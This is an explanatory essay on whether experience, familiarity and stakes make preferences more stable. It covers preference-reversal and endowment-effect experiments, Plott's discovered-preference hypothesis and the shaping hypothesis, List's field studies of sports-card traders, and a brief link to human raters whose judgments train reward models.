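# Do experience, familiarity and stakes make preferences more stable? From market traders to the raters of AI answers

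## What it means for a preference to be constructed, and how it is tested

People construct a preference when they form it at the moment they are asked, from whatever the question draws their attention to. The idea developed in psychology between the late 1960s and the 1990s, as experimenters found that people gave conflicting answers to questions that should have had a single answer. Economists infer what people value from what they choose and what they will pay, and public agencies put prices on clean air or wetlands by surveying the people who benefit. If people form their answers during the survey, it is less clear what those prices measure.

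A common reply is that the subjects in these experiments are mostly students, with little practice at the task and little to gain or lose. On this view, preferences become stable once people have experience of choosing, know the objects and have something at stake. Researchers have since tested this on sports-card dealers, students in repeated laboratory markets and survey respondents.

### Looking up a preference and making one up

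A person who drinks coffee every morning knows whether she takes milk and can say so if asked. If she is asked how much extra tax she would pay to clear the haze over a distant national park, she probably has no answer ready and has to work one out. Her answer may depend on whether the question mentioned forests, asthma or the price of petrol.

In his 1995 review *The Construction of Preference*, the psychologist Slovic describes three ways people might hold values. The values might already exist, as body temperature does, so that people read them off with some error. People might know them directly, as they know the multiplication table. Or people might form them only when somebody asks. Slovic thinks the evidence favours the third view for options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as gambles, jobs, homes and surgical treatments. He argues that people have no "master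 list" to consult for these options. They start from a number in front of them and adjust it, go by the attribute that seems most important, or ignore differences that look minor.

The usual test for whether a preference is constructed relies on procedure invariance, the principle that two equivalent ways of asking should put the options in the same order, much as a pan balance and a sliding scale agree on which of two stones is heavier. When two procedures disagree, at least one of the answers was partly shaped by the procedure. Agreement is weaker evidence that the preference was not constructed, because both questions can bring the same passing consideration to mind.

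### Preference reversals

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave the demonstration from which most later work starts. They built pairs of bets with nearly the same expected value, meaning the average amount that a bet would pay over many plays. Each pair had a "P bet", with a high probability of a modest win, and a "$ bet", with a lower probability of a large one. For example:

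- P bet: 99% chance to win $4, 1% chance to lose $1. Expected value: 0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95.
- $ bet: 33% chance to win $16, 67% chance to lose $2. Expected value: 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94.

In the first experiment, 173 male undergraduates chose the bet they would rather play from each pair. After about an hour of other work, they named the lowest price at which they would sell a ticket to play each bet. Neither task involved real money. Someone who values one bet more than the other should both choose it and price it higher, but 127 of the 173 (73%) put the higher price on the $ bet every time they had chosen the P bet. Choosing one option while putting a higher price or score on the other is called a preference reversal.

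Neither indifference between the bets nor carelessness explains the reversals well. The students' average rating of how strongly they preferred the chosen bet was 2.94 on a four-point scale, and it was as high for reversals as for consistent answers. Careless people should err in both directions, but 42.5% of responses paired a choice of the P bet with a higher price on the $ bet, against 3.1% with the opposite mismatch. Lichtenstein and Slovic also fitted a model in which a person truly prefers the P bet with probability *p*, and sometimes slips when choosing and sometimes when pricing. To match the data, *p*(1 − *p*) would have to equal 0.295, but it cannot exceed 0.25, so no rate of slips can make the model fit.

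In a further experiment, 14 students took part one at a time, with long instructions, three rounds of every decision and real winnings of up to $8. Six reversed at every opportunity and five did so sometimes. The experimenter then tried to persuade these eleven to change their answers. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. The others were told about a "money pump", in which the experimenter sells a student the $ bet at the student's own price, swaps it for the P bet he prefers, buys that back at the lower price he set for it, and starts again. Three more then changed an answer, while two held out and said their answers reflected how they felt.

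In an interview transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic, a student chose three times between a bet with 35 chances in 36 of winning 400 points and one with 11 chances in 36 of winning 1,600. He chose the safer bet every time. But when asked to price the bets, he valued the safer one at 400 points each time and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. His ranking of the bets stayed the same within each task, but the two tasks produced opposite rankings. Repeating a question is therefore a limited test of whether a preference is settled.

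Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, found the same pattern among casino patrons in Las Vegas as among students. In one pair, the P bet offered an 11/12 chance to win 12 chips and a 1/12 chance to lose 24, while the $ bet offered a 2/12 chance to win 79 and a 10/12 chance to lose 5. Both bets were worth nine chips on average, at 25 cents a chip. According to Slovic, the patrons chose the two about equally often, but 87% of those who chose the P bet asked a higher price for the $ bet. The patrons had presumably gambled before, but few can have had practice at naming a selling price for a gamble.

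Lichtenstein and Slovic offered an explanation in which people construct their preferences as they do each task. To price an attractive bet, people start from the amount they could win and adjust downwards for the odds, usually by too little, which inflates the price of the $ bet. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point, so they give the odds more weight. One student said that the two tasks gave him "two different perspectives on the problem". In later work that fits this account, reversals fell from 41% to 24% when experimenters replaced cash prizes with things like a cinema pass or a dinner for two, which do not translate directly into a price.

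Reversals also occur in choices that don't involve gambles. Slovic describes a problem with two road-safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When people chose between them, 67% took the programme that saved more lives. Other people saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled it in to make the programmes equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% would choose the programme that saved more lives, so it is hard to say which percentage reflects the public's preference.

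### The endowment effect and its two measures

Two equivalent questions can also differ in what the person already holds. The endowment effect is people's observed tendency to keep or overprice what they have been given, whatever the reason. Researchers measure it in two standard ways.

The exchange test is the simpler one. Experimenters give people one of two goods at random, offer to swap it for the other, and count the swaps. Knetsch (1989), in *The Endowment Effect and Evidence of Nonreversible Indifference Curves*, ran it with students at the University of Victoria. One class received coffee mugs, filled in a short questionnaire, and then heard that they could swap the mug for a 400-gram Swiss chocolate bar. Another class started with the chocolate and could swap it for a mug. To swap, students only had to hold up a piece of coloured paper. A third group started with neither good and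 chose between them.

| Starting position | People | Left with the mug | Left with the chocolate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given the mug | 76 | 89% | 11% |
| Given the chocolate | 87 | 10% | 90% |
| Given neither | 55 | 56% | 44% |

The test needs no information about which good people like better. Let *m* be the share who would pick the mug if they owned neither. If ownership makes no difference, a share 1 − *m* of the mug owners will swap, and so will a share *m* of the chocolate owners. With half the people in each position, the total is

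½(1 − *m*) + ½*m* = ½

whatever *m* is. Ericson and Fuster (2013), in *The Endowment Effect*, a review of the literature, give the case in which 80% prefer the mug: 80% of the chocolate owners swap and 20% of the mug owners do, which again averages 50%. In Knetsch's experiment the rates were 11% and 10%, or roughly 17 people out of 163.

One can express the size of the gap as how much likelier a person is to leave with a good after receiving it than after receiving the other one. Writing *k* for the share who keep what they get:

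ratio = (*k*(mug) + *k*(chocolate)) ÷ ((1 − *k*(mug)) + (1 − *k*(chocolate)))

= (0.89 + 0.90) ÷ (0.11 + 0.10) = 1.79 ÷ 0.21 ≈ 8.5

If ownership did not matter, the ratio would be 1. It is 8.9 for the mug (0.89 ÷ 0.10) and 8.2 for the chocolate (0.90 ÷ 0.11).

The other measure compares the most a person would pay for a good (willingness to pay, or WTP) with the least they would accept to give it up (willingness to accept, or WTA). Under standard theory the two should be almost equal for cheap goods, because owning something like a mug hardly makes anyone richer, but surveys had long found otherwise. Knetsch cites duck hunters who would pay $247 on average to prevent the loss of a habitat but wanted $1,044 to accept it. Those were hypothetical questions about something people never buy or sell, so he also ran a version with real chocolate and real dollars. Students who started with two chocolate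 bars valued a bar at $1.83 on average, compared with $0.90 for students who started with two dollars. He first checked that each group understood the pricing rule, and stopped the experiment in any group where more than a quarter got it wrong.

In *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990) used a market to test whether owning something changes how much people value it. They gave mugs to half of a class of 44 Cornell students and asked everyone at what prices they would sell or buy. If ownership did not affect value, about half the mugs, or 11, should have changed hands in each round. Trade reached only 20% of the predicted level for mugs and 41% for boxed pens. Median selling prices were more than twice the median buying prices. The same students had just traded tokens with a fixed cash value under the same rules, and trade in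 the tokens matched the prediction, so confusion about the rules or the effort of trading is unlikely to explain why so few mugs were traded.

The exchange test reveals little about the size of the effect, as Ericson and Fuster point out, because a slight preference for what one already holds can sway many people who were close to indifferent. The price gap does measure size, but buying and selling differ in more ways than ownership. People may, for instance, ask high and offer low out of habit. Researchers also dispute the cause, and some reject the name "endowment effect" because they think it presumes a particular cause. The leading account is loss aversion, the idea that giving something up hurts more than getting it pleases.

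A loss-averse person could have completely settled preferences about gains and losses, rather than final possessions, and still keep whichever good she was given. So an endowment effect shows that her choice depends on her starting point, but not that she made up her mind on the spot. Preference reversals are better evidence that preferences are constructed in this way.

### Experience, familiarity and stakes

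Experience here means practice in making a given kind of choice or trade. Familiarity means prior knowledge of the objects being chosen or traded. Stakes are what the person choosing gains or loses by the choice.

Experience, familiarity and stakes can vary separately, though people often treat them as the same thing. Suppose a woman who has eaten out every week for twenty years sits down in a restaurant abroad and does not recognise a single dish. She has a lot of experience in ordering but no familiarity with the food, and only one dinner is at stake. If she has a severe nut allergy, the stakes are much higher, but her experience and familiarity are unchanged.

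The classic experiments also combine experience, familiarity and stakes unevenly. Knetsch notes that his students knew both the mugs, which the university bookstore sold, and the chocolate bars, which local shops sold. Familiarity with the goods was evidently not enough to get people to swap, but the students had no particular practice at bartering and the stakes were low.

Experience, familiarity and stakes are all candidate moderators, meaning conditions that make an effect stronger or weaker. Finding a moderator shows when an effect appears, but not why. Slovic reports that preference reversals survived several attempts by economists to remove them with better incentives, but that later experimenters eliminated them in market settings with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. The market may have helped people find out what they had wanted all along, which is roughly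 the economist Charles Plott's discovered-preference hypothesis. People may instead have picked up a habit, such as never pricing a bet far above its likely payout, that let them avoid the penalties without learning anything about what they wanted. Or they may have watched the prices that others paid and moved towards them.

All of these explanations predict that the anomaly fades with practice, so seeing it fade doesn't show which is right, but other evidence might. If people are copying a price, their valuations should move when the experimenter shows them a different one. If they have learned a habit, it should carry over to unfamiliar goods in the same task, but may disappear when the task changes. If they have discovered a preference, it should survive both a different price and a new task. When experience isn't randomly assigned, its effect is also hard to separate from differences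 between the people who have it and those who don't. The experienced sports-card traders whom the economist John List studied were more willing to swap than novices, but people who swap readily may also be more likely to become traders.

The same question arises in artificial intelligence, because developers of AI systems use human judgments as training data. Raters compare two answers from a language model and mark the better one. A reward model, a separate model trained to predict those judgments, then scores new answers, and developers adjust the language model to earn higher scores. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this procedure assumes the raters have preferences for the comparison to capture. They accept that the assumption is reasonable where one answer is clearly better. It is less secure for unfamiliar or value-laden questions, where a rater may form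 a judgment during the comparison that would come out differently in another context. A reward model trained on settled judgments learns something about what people want from an answer, but if the judgments are improvised, it also learns what the layout, wording and order of the answers made salient. How settled the judgments are may depend partly on how practised the raters are, how well they know the subject and whether their verdict has consequences.

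## Theories of what experience does to preferences

Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper on prospect theory documented many ways in which people's choices between gambles depart from standard economic theory. In a short passage, they played these departures down. They argued, without giving evidence, that people normally correct their preferences when they realise they are inconsistent, so anomalies should appear mainly where people have no chance to notice. Sugden (2024), in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, calls the passage a surprising concession and thinks it may have been tactical.

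As experimenters found more anomalies in the 1980s and 1990s, many economists defended standard theory with the same argument. They added that people have a chance to notice their mistakes in the decisions that matter most for economics. Plott developed this into the discovered-preference hypothesis.

### Plott's hypothesis

Plott (1996), in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes*, argued that people have coherent preferences which their choices may not reveal at first. As Sugden describes Plott's view, people facing an unfamiliar task are open to all sorts of biases, but with enough incentive and practice they arrive at "considered choices" that reflect stable underlying preferences. Tufano (2008), in *Are ‘True’ Preferences Revealed in Repeated Markets?*, quotes Plott's remark that people "acquire an understanding of what they want through a process of reflection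 and practice". Plott thought people discover their beliefs and attitude to risk in the same way, much as they find out facts about their surroundings.

Both incentives and practice matter in this account. People have little reason to reflect when nothing is at stake, and they have no chance to learn from a large decision they make only once. Knetsch's mug experiment gave students one chance to swap a cheap object, so Plott could accept all its results without giving up his hypothesis.

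Plott's hypothesis is hard to refute because its conditions don't specify how much practice is enough. If people still reverse their preferences after twenty rounds, a defender can argue that they needed forty. The hypothesis's predictions about the effects of practice are easier to test. Anomalies should shrink with practice, and people with the same tastes should reach the same valuations whatever prices they saw while learning. The second prediction matters more, because the rival theories also allow anomalies to fade.

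### Kahneman's comment and a possible reply

In a comment on Plott's paper, Kahneman objected that Plott kept the rational model wherever it worked and brought in special mechanisms wherever it failed. He said Plott treated rational behaviour as needing no explanation and assumed that people who behaved irrationally were still rational underneath. Kahneman called this division of labour "deeply problematic".

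He compared it with the study of eyesight. People generally judge distances well, but they overestimate them in fog. These mistakes show that people use blur as a cue to distance, which is also part of the reason they judge distances well on clear days. A researcher who followed Plott's approach would treat accurate vision as normal and try to explain only the mistakes, and so would miss how the accurate judgments come about.

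The same goes for the prices people put on gambles. If they start from the largest prize and adjust for the odds, that method produces both their reasonable and unreasonable prices. Practice might improve the adjustment or teach people to start from a different number. Kahneman argues that a theory of learning should explain which of these happens.

Plott had already outlined a reply. In *Rational Choice in Experimental Markets*, he accepted that direct tests can reject rational choice theory. He kept the theory because no alternative was as useful to economists, who use it to model bidding and speculation and to design new institutions. He opens his 1996 paper with the related point that economists study individuals mainly to understand groups such as markets and committees. On that view, it may be enough to know that practised traders behave coherently, without knowing what happens in their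 heads.

This is a reasonable defence of the theory as a tool for predicting markets. It is less useful for judging whether a particular person's answer reflects something she already wanted. For that purpose, the theory still needs the mechanism Kahneman asked for.

### The rational agent inside

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, make a related objection to behavioural welfare economics, which tries to work out what is good for people whose choices are inconsistent. Economists in this field often treat the inconsistencies as mistakes and try to measure a person's welfare by reconstructing what she would have chosen if she had reasoned correctly. Infante and colleagues argue that this pictures a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, without explaining how the agent inside comes to be rational.

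Infante and colleagues discuss Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler's mug experiments. Students who owned a mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Both groups could leave with the same things, so the difference looks irrational, but it doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low. Infante and colleagues contrast this with households that pay more than they need to for the same electricity. Overpaying can fairly be called a mistake because a lower bill for the same product is better by a standard that doesn't depend on how the household sees the choice, and there is no such standard for the value of a mug.

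The objection partly applies to Plott. He assumes that coherent preferences exist before people discover them, and he doesn't say where they come from. But his empirical claim, that practice and incentives lead people to settled and consistent choices, could be true without any inner agent. Suppose that after ten rounds both groups of students valued the mug at about $5. An economist could use this finding about their behaviour to predict the next round, but would need a further argument to show that $5 is what the students had wanted from the start, or that a public agency should treat it as their real valuation.

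Kahneman took a position between Plott's and Sugden's. In emails with Sugden in 2015, he said that people often feel that one of their conflicting answers better expresses their "true self". His example was a pair of questions about a theatregoer who has lost either a ticket or the same amount in cash, and must decide whether to buy a ticket. In informal trials, people who first refused to replace the lost ticket often changed their minds after answering the question about cash. People who answered the cash question first chose to buy in both cases. Another problem, about saving lives, was worded in terms of either lives saved or lives lost. People who saw that their answers to the two versions conflicted were "dumbfounded", and didn't feel that one answer was more their own.

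If Kahneman is right, people who reflect sometimes reach an answer they accept as their own and sometimes find no underlying preference. Sugden doubted that people consistently judge which situations bring out their true selves. They agreed that their disagreement was largely empirical.

### How a market could correct mistakes

Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, are sceptical of the discovered-preference hypothesis, but they describe the most precise mechanism for it. They call this mechanism market discipline, in which people correct the errors that have caused them losses.

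Take an auction where the winners pay a price that someone else's bid sets, so that nobody gains by bidding less than the good is worth to them. Let *v* be what the good is really worth to a bidder, *b* her bid and *p* the price. Only two kinds of mistake cost her anything:

- *b* > *p* > *v*: she buys, and pays more than the good is worth to her.
- *v* > *p* ≥ *b*: she fails to buy at a price she would have been glad to pay.

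Suppose a mug is worth £10 to a buyer and she bids £7. If the price is £8.50, she misses a gain of £1.50. If it is £5, she gets the mug cheaply, and if it is £12, she is right not to buy. Her bid is £3 too low in all three cases, but only the first gives her a reason to bid more next time.

A market can therefore work as Plott expected while many people in it keep bidding the wrong amount. The traders who determine the price are the most likely to lose money by their mistakes, so the price should come to reflect their real valuations. People whose bids are far from the price may never learn from their mistakes. For this reason, Loomes and colleagues treat market prices and individual behaviour as separate tests.

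The feedback in these markets also shows people only the price and whether they traded, not whether they enjoy the mug. Loomes and colleagues therefore distinguish repeated markets from repeated consumption. The economists Braga and Starmer similarly distinguish institutional learning, about how the task or market works, from value learning, about one's own tastes.

A bidder who is used to haggling might at first offer less for a mug than it is worth to her. After a few rounds she realises that her bid doesn't set the price she pays, and she stops underbidding. Her taste for mugs hasn't changed, but what she has learned about the auction should help her with any good sold under the same rules. If she instead drinks from the mug for a week and finds it too heavy, she has learned something about her tastes that won't help her value a pen. Researchers who study swapping similarly distinguish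 doubt about which good one prefers (choice uncertainty) from doubt about the act of trading (trade uncertainty).

Either kind of learning could make an anomaly shrink with practice. If the cause is mostly institutional learning, people may have known what they wanted from the beginning and expressed it badly, which fits Plott's account most easily. If they had to find out what they liked, the way they found out matters.

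### Learning tastes by trying things

*Preference Discovery* (Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, 2017) turns the discovered-preference hypothesis into a formal theory of choice, in which people learn their preferences through experience. Trying something new means giving up something they already know they like, so people may stop trying things while there are still untried goods they would enjoy.

*Preference Discovery* (Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, 2019) reports an online experiment in which the same economists tested this idea with 646 people. In each round, participants spent a small budget on "bread" and whichever of nine imaginary fruits were available. Every unit cost the same. Bread was always worth 65 points a unit, and each fruit had a fixed value between 50 and 80 points, set at random for each participant. Participants saw only a rough guess at a fruit's value until they bought a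 unit of it, and then they saw the true value. At the end, their points were converted into real money.

Some invented numbers show why a sensible person might never try a fruit. Suppose the guess leads her to believe that a fruit has a one in five chance of being worth 75 and a four in five chance of being worth 50. On average she expects 55, so buying one unit in place of bread costs her 10 points. If the fruit turns out to be worth 75, she gains 10 points on every unit she buys from then on. Her budget is three units a round and the fruit appears in a quarter of rounds, so with *r* rounds left she can expect to buy 0.75*r* units. Trying it pays if

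1/5 × 10 × 0.75*r* > 10

which means that she needs at least seven rounds to go. With a budget of six units, she needs only four. The experiment bore this out in broad terms: people with less money or fewer rounds left more goods untried, and they were also less likely to learn their tastes for rare goods. Participants didn't follow this kind of calculation exactly. In only 61% of cases did they choose the purchases that looked best on their current beliefs, and some of the departures were experiments with new fruits.

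Participants learned most but not all of their preferences, and changed their choices mainly in the early rounds. Over time their beliefs also became too pessimistic, because they bought the fruits they overrated and corrected those beliefs, but never learned the value of fruits they underrated and didn't buy. Noisier guesses made people less likely to try valuable fruits and more likely to try poor ones.

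Delaney and colleagues' experiment shows that stable choices are weak evidence that people have fully discovered their tastes, even if Plott is right that they have tastes to discover. Someone who has stopped trying new things can choose consistently without having found what she likes best. The experiment can't show that Plott is right, because the researchers assigned participants their tastes.

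Ferreira and Gravel (2024), in *Revealing preference discovery*, ask what an observer could learn from the choices of a person who is still discovering her tastes. Standard theory ignores the order in which people choose, but that order is crucial when they are discovering their tastes. In the simplest of their models, a person learns which of two things she prefers once she has tried both. Until then, she may choose them in any order. Afterwards, among the things she has tried, she must always pick the one she likes best.

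They illustrate this with a traveller who has never eaten Indian food. In the table, two travellers see the same four menus in different orders and make the same choice from each.

| Meal | First traveller | Second traveller |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Paneer, from dahl, paneer and dosa | Paneer, from paneer and dosa |
| 2 | Dahl, from dahl and paneer | Dahl, from dahl and dosa |
| 3 | Paneer, from paneer and dosa | Paneer, from dahl, paneer and dosa |
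| 4 | Dahl, from dahl and dosa | Dahl, from dahl and paneer |

Each traveller picks paneer over dahl once and dahl over paneer once. The first makes both choices before she has tried dahl, so she may just be finding out what she likes. The second has tried both dishes by her third meal, when she picks paneer. At her fourth she picks dahl over paneer, and discovery in this sense can't explain that switch.

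Ferreira and Gravel also describe stricter models. If the traveller starts with a ranking of the dishes, perhaps from a guidebook, she can change a dish's rank only when she first tastes it. If she knows which dishes will be on later menus, she has more reason to try something she can order again.

Their test is demanding because all their models assume that one taste is enough for people to learn what they like, while Plott allowed for as much practice as people need. A defender of Plott could say that the second traveller hadn't eaten enough dahl. The test is also lenient, because someone who made up an opinion at the first mouthful and repeated it ever after would pass.

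### Stored answers and rules

On the constructive view, most experienced people may be building through experience, one entry at a time, the master list of values that Slovic thinks people lack, rather than discovering values they already had.

Suppose a man buying his first bicycle helmet finds models at £20, £40 and £70, and takes the middle one because it seems sensible. Five years later he looks for another at around £40, because that is what he pays for a helmet. His choices are consistent, and he would defend them if asked. But if the first shop had stocked helmets at £40, £70 and £120, he might have bought the £70 one and gone on paying about £70 just as consistently.

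People can also store rules. The helmet buyer may have learned to avoid the cheapest and most expensive options, a rule that would also work for kettles. Loomes and colleagues make a similar point about money pumps like the one Lichtenstein and Slovic described to their students. In ordinary life these are mostly confidence tricks, which people probably avoid through simple habits, such as ignoring unexpected offers at the door, rather than by making their preferences consistent.

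Discovery and construction can therefore look the same until the task changes. A discovered preference should survive that change. The theories also differ on whether the starting point matters. The price range in the first shop shouldn't matter in the long run if people discover what helmets are worth to them, but it may matter for years if they construct an answer there and remember it.

A weakness of the constructive view is that it can explain almost any result. If experienced people answer different questions consistently, its proponents can say that those people have stored a very general rule. The view becomes testable when its proponents specify the cue that people use.

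### Drifting towards the price

Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2003), in *Do anomalies disappear in repeated markets?*, set out the shaping hypothesis, which holds that people in repeated markets move their valuations towards the prices they have seen, even when those prices carry no relevant information about the good. It assumes that people's preferences start out vague and that prices help to form them, which makes shaping a special case of preference construction.

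People can have good reasons to follow a price. Someone who plans to resell a painting should care what others pay for it, and a diner may reasonably suspect that a busy restaurant is good. Tufano excludes such cases and limits the hypothesis to goods that people value for their own use, where other people's tastes are no guide to their own.

Shaping can make an anomaly fade even though nobody has learned anything about what they want. Many experiments on the gap between buying and selling prices used second-price auctions. In the buying version, the highest bidder buys at the second-highest bid. In the selling version, the person with the lowest asking price sells at the second-lowest. Suppose five buyers bid £1, £2, £3, £4 and £5, and five sellers ask £4, £6, £8, £10 and £12. The median bid is £3 and the median asking price is £8, a gap of £5. But the buyers see a price of £4, above their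 median, and the sellers see £6, below theirs. If everyone moves halfway towards the price they saw, the medians become £3.50 and £7, and the gap shrinks to £3.50. If this continues, the gap approaches £2. An economist could easily mistake the shrinking gap for people discovering their true preferences, when the rules of the auction have produced it.

Tufano writes the simplest version of shaping as

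*b*(next) = *b* + *θ*(*p* − *b*)

where *b* is a person's current bid, *p* is the price she has just seen and *θ* is a number between 0 and 1. If *θ* is 0, she ignores the price, and if it is 1, she copies it.

Suppose Ana bids for jars of an unfamiliar honey at weekly auctions in two towns. The honey usually sells for £6 in one town and £14 in the other. She wants it for herself, can't resell it, and has no reason to think the price reflects its quality. She tastes a spoonful before each auction. In the first week she bids £8 in both towns, and she ignores one auction when she bids in the other.

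If she is discovering her preference, suppose the honey is really worth £10 to her and each tasting halves the remaining error. If the price is shaping her bids, suppose *θ* is ½.

| Week | Discovery, either town | Shaping, £6 town | Shaping, £14 town |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £8.00 | £8.00 | £8.00 |
| 2 | £9.00 | £7.00 | £11.00 |
| 3 | £9.50 | £6.50 | £12.50 |
| 4 | £9.75 | £6.25 | £13.25 |
| 5 | £9.88 | £6.13 | £13.63 |
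| Eventually | £10.00 | £6.00 | £14.00 |

Under discovery, Ana ends up at £10 for honey wherever she bids, while under shaping she comes to value it at £6 in one town and £14 in the other. Her bids settle in every column, so an observer who sees only that they have stopped changing in the £6 town can't tell whether she has discovered what honey is worth to her.

Market discipline would have no effect on her in either town. If she bids £8 for honey worth £10, she gets a bargain when the price is £6 and is right not to buy when it is £14, so her mistake never does her any harm. If she learned only from the auction results, and not from tasting the honey or taking the price as a cue, she would go on bidding £8.

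Researchers can't run one person through two markets without the first affecting the second, so they assign different people to markets at random. According to Tufano, average bids should start out similar in every market. If people are discovering their preferences, the averages should stay similar, though the spread of bids within a market may go up or down. If markets are shaping preferences, bids should converge within each market while average bids in different markets drift apart. His own auctions showed the shaping pattern, but *Market experience eliminates some anomalies--and creates new ones* reports little drift towards observed prices.

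### What each theory predicts

Consistency alone can't decide between these theories, because values people discover through repetition can look as orderly as values shaped by an earlier number. In valuation surveys, *Testing preference formation in learning design contingent valuation* distinguishes values people had before the survey, values they discover through repetition, values that are consistent but arbitrary because an earlier number shaped them, and answers that are both inconsistent and arbitrary.

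The table compares the theories' predictions about things researchers can observe. Some cells have no published prediction behind them, and the entries on stakes for construction and shaping in particular are inferences from how each theory works. Discovery has two rows because learning by practice in a market and learning by consuming goods lead to different predictions.

| Theory | Speed of learning | Transfer to other goods | Dependence on the path taken | Effect of higher stakes |
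|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery through practice | Gradual, and quicker with good incentives and feedback | Knowledge of how the task works carries over, but tastes for a new good may need learning | None in the long run: people reach the same values whatever prices they saw | Brings choices closer to underlying preferences, especially where mistakes are costly |
| Discovery through consumption | Quick for each good a person tries, but she may never try some goods | Little, because she has to try each good | Tried goods end at their true value, while a bad first impression can keep others untried | More money to spend, or more chances to use what she learns, makes trying things worthwhile |
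| Construction, with stored answers and rules | Can be immediate, because one answer is enough to repeat | Rules carry over to similar tasks, but stored answers don't | Strong: the cues present at the first choice can have a lasting effect | More careful thought, which may not make answers agree when the question changes |
| Shaping by prices | Starts with the first price people see and ends when bids reach a steady price | Little, unless people use the price of one good as a guide to another | Strong: values depend on which prices people saw | No clear effect, because people follow the price even when their bids cost them nothing |

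## Field evidence from traders and collectors

Laboratory sessions rarely last more than an hour or two, but the economists Colin Camerer and Robin Hogarth argue that useful know-how builds up over days or years. Markets for collectibles are a more promising place to look for the effects of long practice, because they include both newcomers and people who have traded every week for years.

John List recalls in *The Effect of Market Experience on the WTA/WTP Disparity* (2000) that he paid for his economics degree by dealing in sports cards. At first he was nervous about trading, while more experienced dealers readily gave up their own cards for ones they wanted. Within a few months he was trading more than five times as much. He wondered whether beginners grow out of the endowment effect.

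### Swapping at a sports-card show

In December 1999 List ran the exchange test at a sports-card show in Orlando, Florida, and later published the results in *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?* (List, 2003). The participants were 74 dealers and 74 other visitors. Each filled in a five-minute survey and received a piece of baseball memorabilia as payment, either a ticket stub from the 1996 game in which Cal Ripken Jr. broke the world record for consecutive games played or a certificate marking Nolan Ryan's 300th win in 1990. The experimenter then brought the other item out from under the table and offered to swap.

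List had been to both games and collected the items in bulk. Few of the participants had ever seen either item, so most can't have had practice trading them or known the going price. In a pre-test at an earlier show, 27 of 50 people preferred the ticket and 23 the certificate. More than 95% of the participants said they would keep the item for their own collection. This matters because economists don't expect an endowment effect for goods that people mean to resell, such as a shop's stock.

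| Group | People | Swapped the ticket | Swapped the certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dealers | 74 | 45.7% | 43.6% |
| Non-dealers | 74 | 20.0% | 25.6% |

Dealers traded at close to the 50% rate expected if ownership made no difference, while non-dealers traded much less often. Non-dealers were about 3.5 times as likely to leave with an item if they had been given it at the start, compared with 1.25 times for dealers and 8.5 times for Knetsch's students.

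The dealers typically made about 15 trades a month and the non-dealers about six, but some non-dealers traded often, so List split them at six trades a month. Of the 30 who traded at least that often, 14 swapped, compared with 3 of the 44 who traded less. The experienced collectors behaved like dealers although they didn't trade for a living, so the dealers' results probably don't come from a professional habit of treating everything as stock.

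People who traded more often each month were also more likely to swap, after List adjusted for age, sex, income and education. Each extra monthly trade was associated with about 14% higher odds of swapping among non-dealers, but only about 3% among dealers, perhaps because dealers had little left to learn. Years in the market made no detectable difference. Long-time collectors who seldom trade presumably know cards very well, so this result suggests that practice at trading matters more than familiarity with the objects.

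List concluded that the endowment effect essentially disappeared among experienced traders. Their swap rates did not differ significantly from the 50% benchmark, but his tests could easily have missed a modest effect. With 14 swaps among 30 people, the true rate could plausibly be from about 29% to 65%. For the dealers, the range is roughly 33% to 56%. The results do rule out rates close to the 10% or 11% that Knetsch found.

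List then tested collectors in a second market, where people trade souvenir pins at Walt Disney World's Epcot Center. In the pooled data from more than 300 people, the share who swapped rose with the number of trades they made in a month and approached half among the most active. He also ran auctions in which people named prices. The gap between buying and selling prices was again wide among ordinary collectors and small among dealers, so the pattern didn't depend on the exchange test.

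### Who becomes a frequent trader?

None of these comparisons shows that trading changed anybody, because people who swap readily may also be more likely to become frequent traders. Economists call this a selection problem, and List credits Camerer with raising it.

To see how strong the selection would have to be, suppose there are only two kinds of people, and trading never changes either. "Keepers" never swap, while "easy traders" take whichever item they like better, so half of them swap. To produce List's results, about 93% of the experienced non-dealers would have to be easy traders (0.93 × 50% ≈ 47%), compared with about 14% of the inexperienced ones (0.14 × 50% = 7%). That seems like a lot of selection for a hobby that people may take up because they like baseball. Selection could still explain a large part of the difference, with learning explaining the rest.

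List tested some of the same people again about a year later. Retesting helps because it removes any differences between people that stay the same over time. Suppose a person's readiness to swap is

*s* = *a* + *b* × *t*

where *t* is how many trades she makes in a month, *a* is her temperament and *b* is the effect of trading. In a single survey, people with a high *a* may also have a high *t*, so it is hard to measure *b*. But if she takes the test twice, the change in her readiness is

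*s*₂ − *s*₁ = *b* × (*t*₂ − *t*₁)

and her temperament drops out. List concluded that market experience played a significant role in eliminating the endowment effect. In a later paper he wrote that selection had played a part too, but that the effect of experience was larger.

The equation works only if temperament stays fixed. A collector who gets bored with his collection during the year may both trade more and become happier to swap what he is given, and the equation would then overstate the effect of trading. People who lose interest in cards may also stop coming to shows, which makes them hard to retest. In a second paper, *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?*, List (2011) acknowledged that he had relied on modelling assumptions to separate experience from selection. The follow-up makes it less likely that selection explains everything, but a convincing answer requires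 the experimenter to decide who gains experience. List had tried this on a small scale with four weekly trading sessions, and the 2011 paper extended the approach.

### Mugs and chocolate

List (2004), in *Neoclassical Theory Versus Prospect Theory*, tested whether experience trading cards also makes people less reluctant to swap other things. He studied several hundred people from the sports-card market, using mugs and chocolate bars like Knetsch's. Inexperienced traders again tended to keep what they had. Only the most active card traders showed no such tendency, and List concluded that they had become more willing to part with their possessions.

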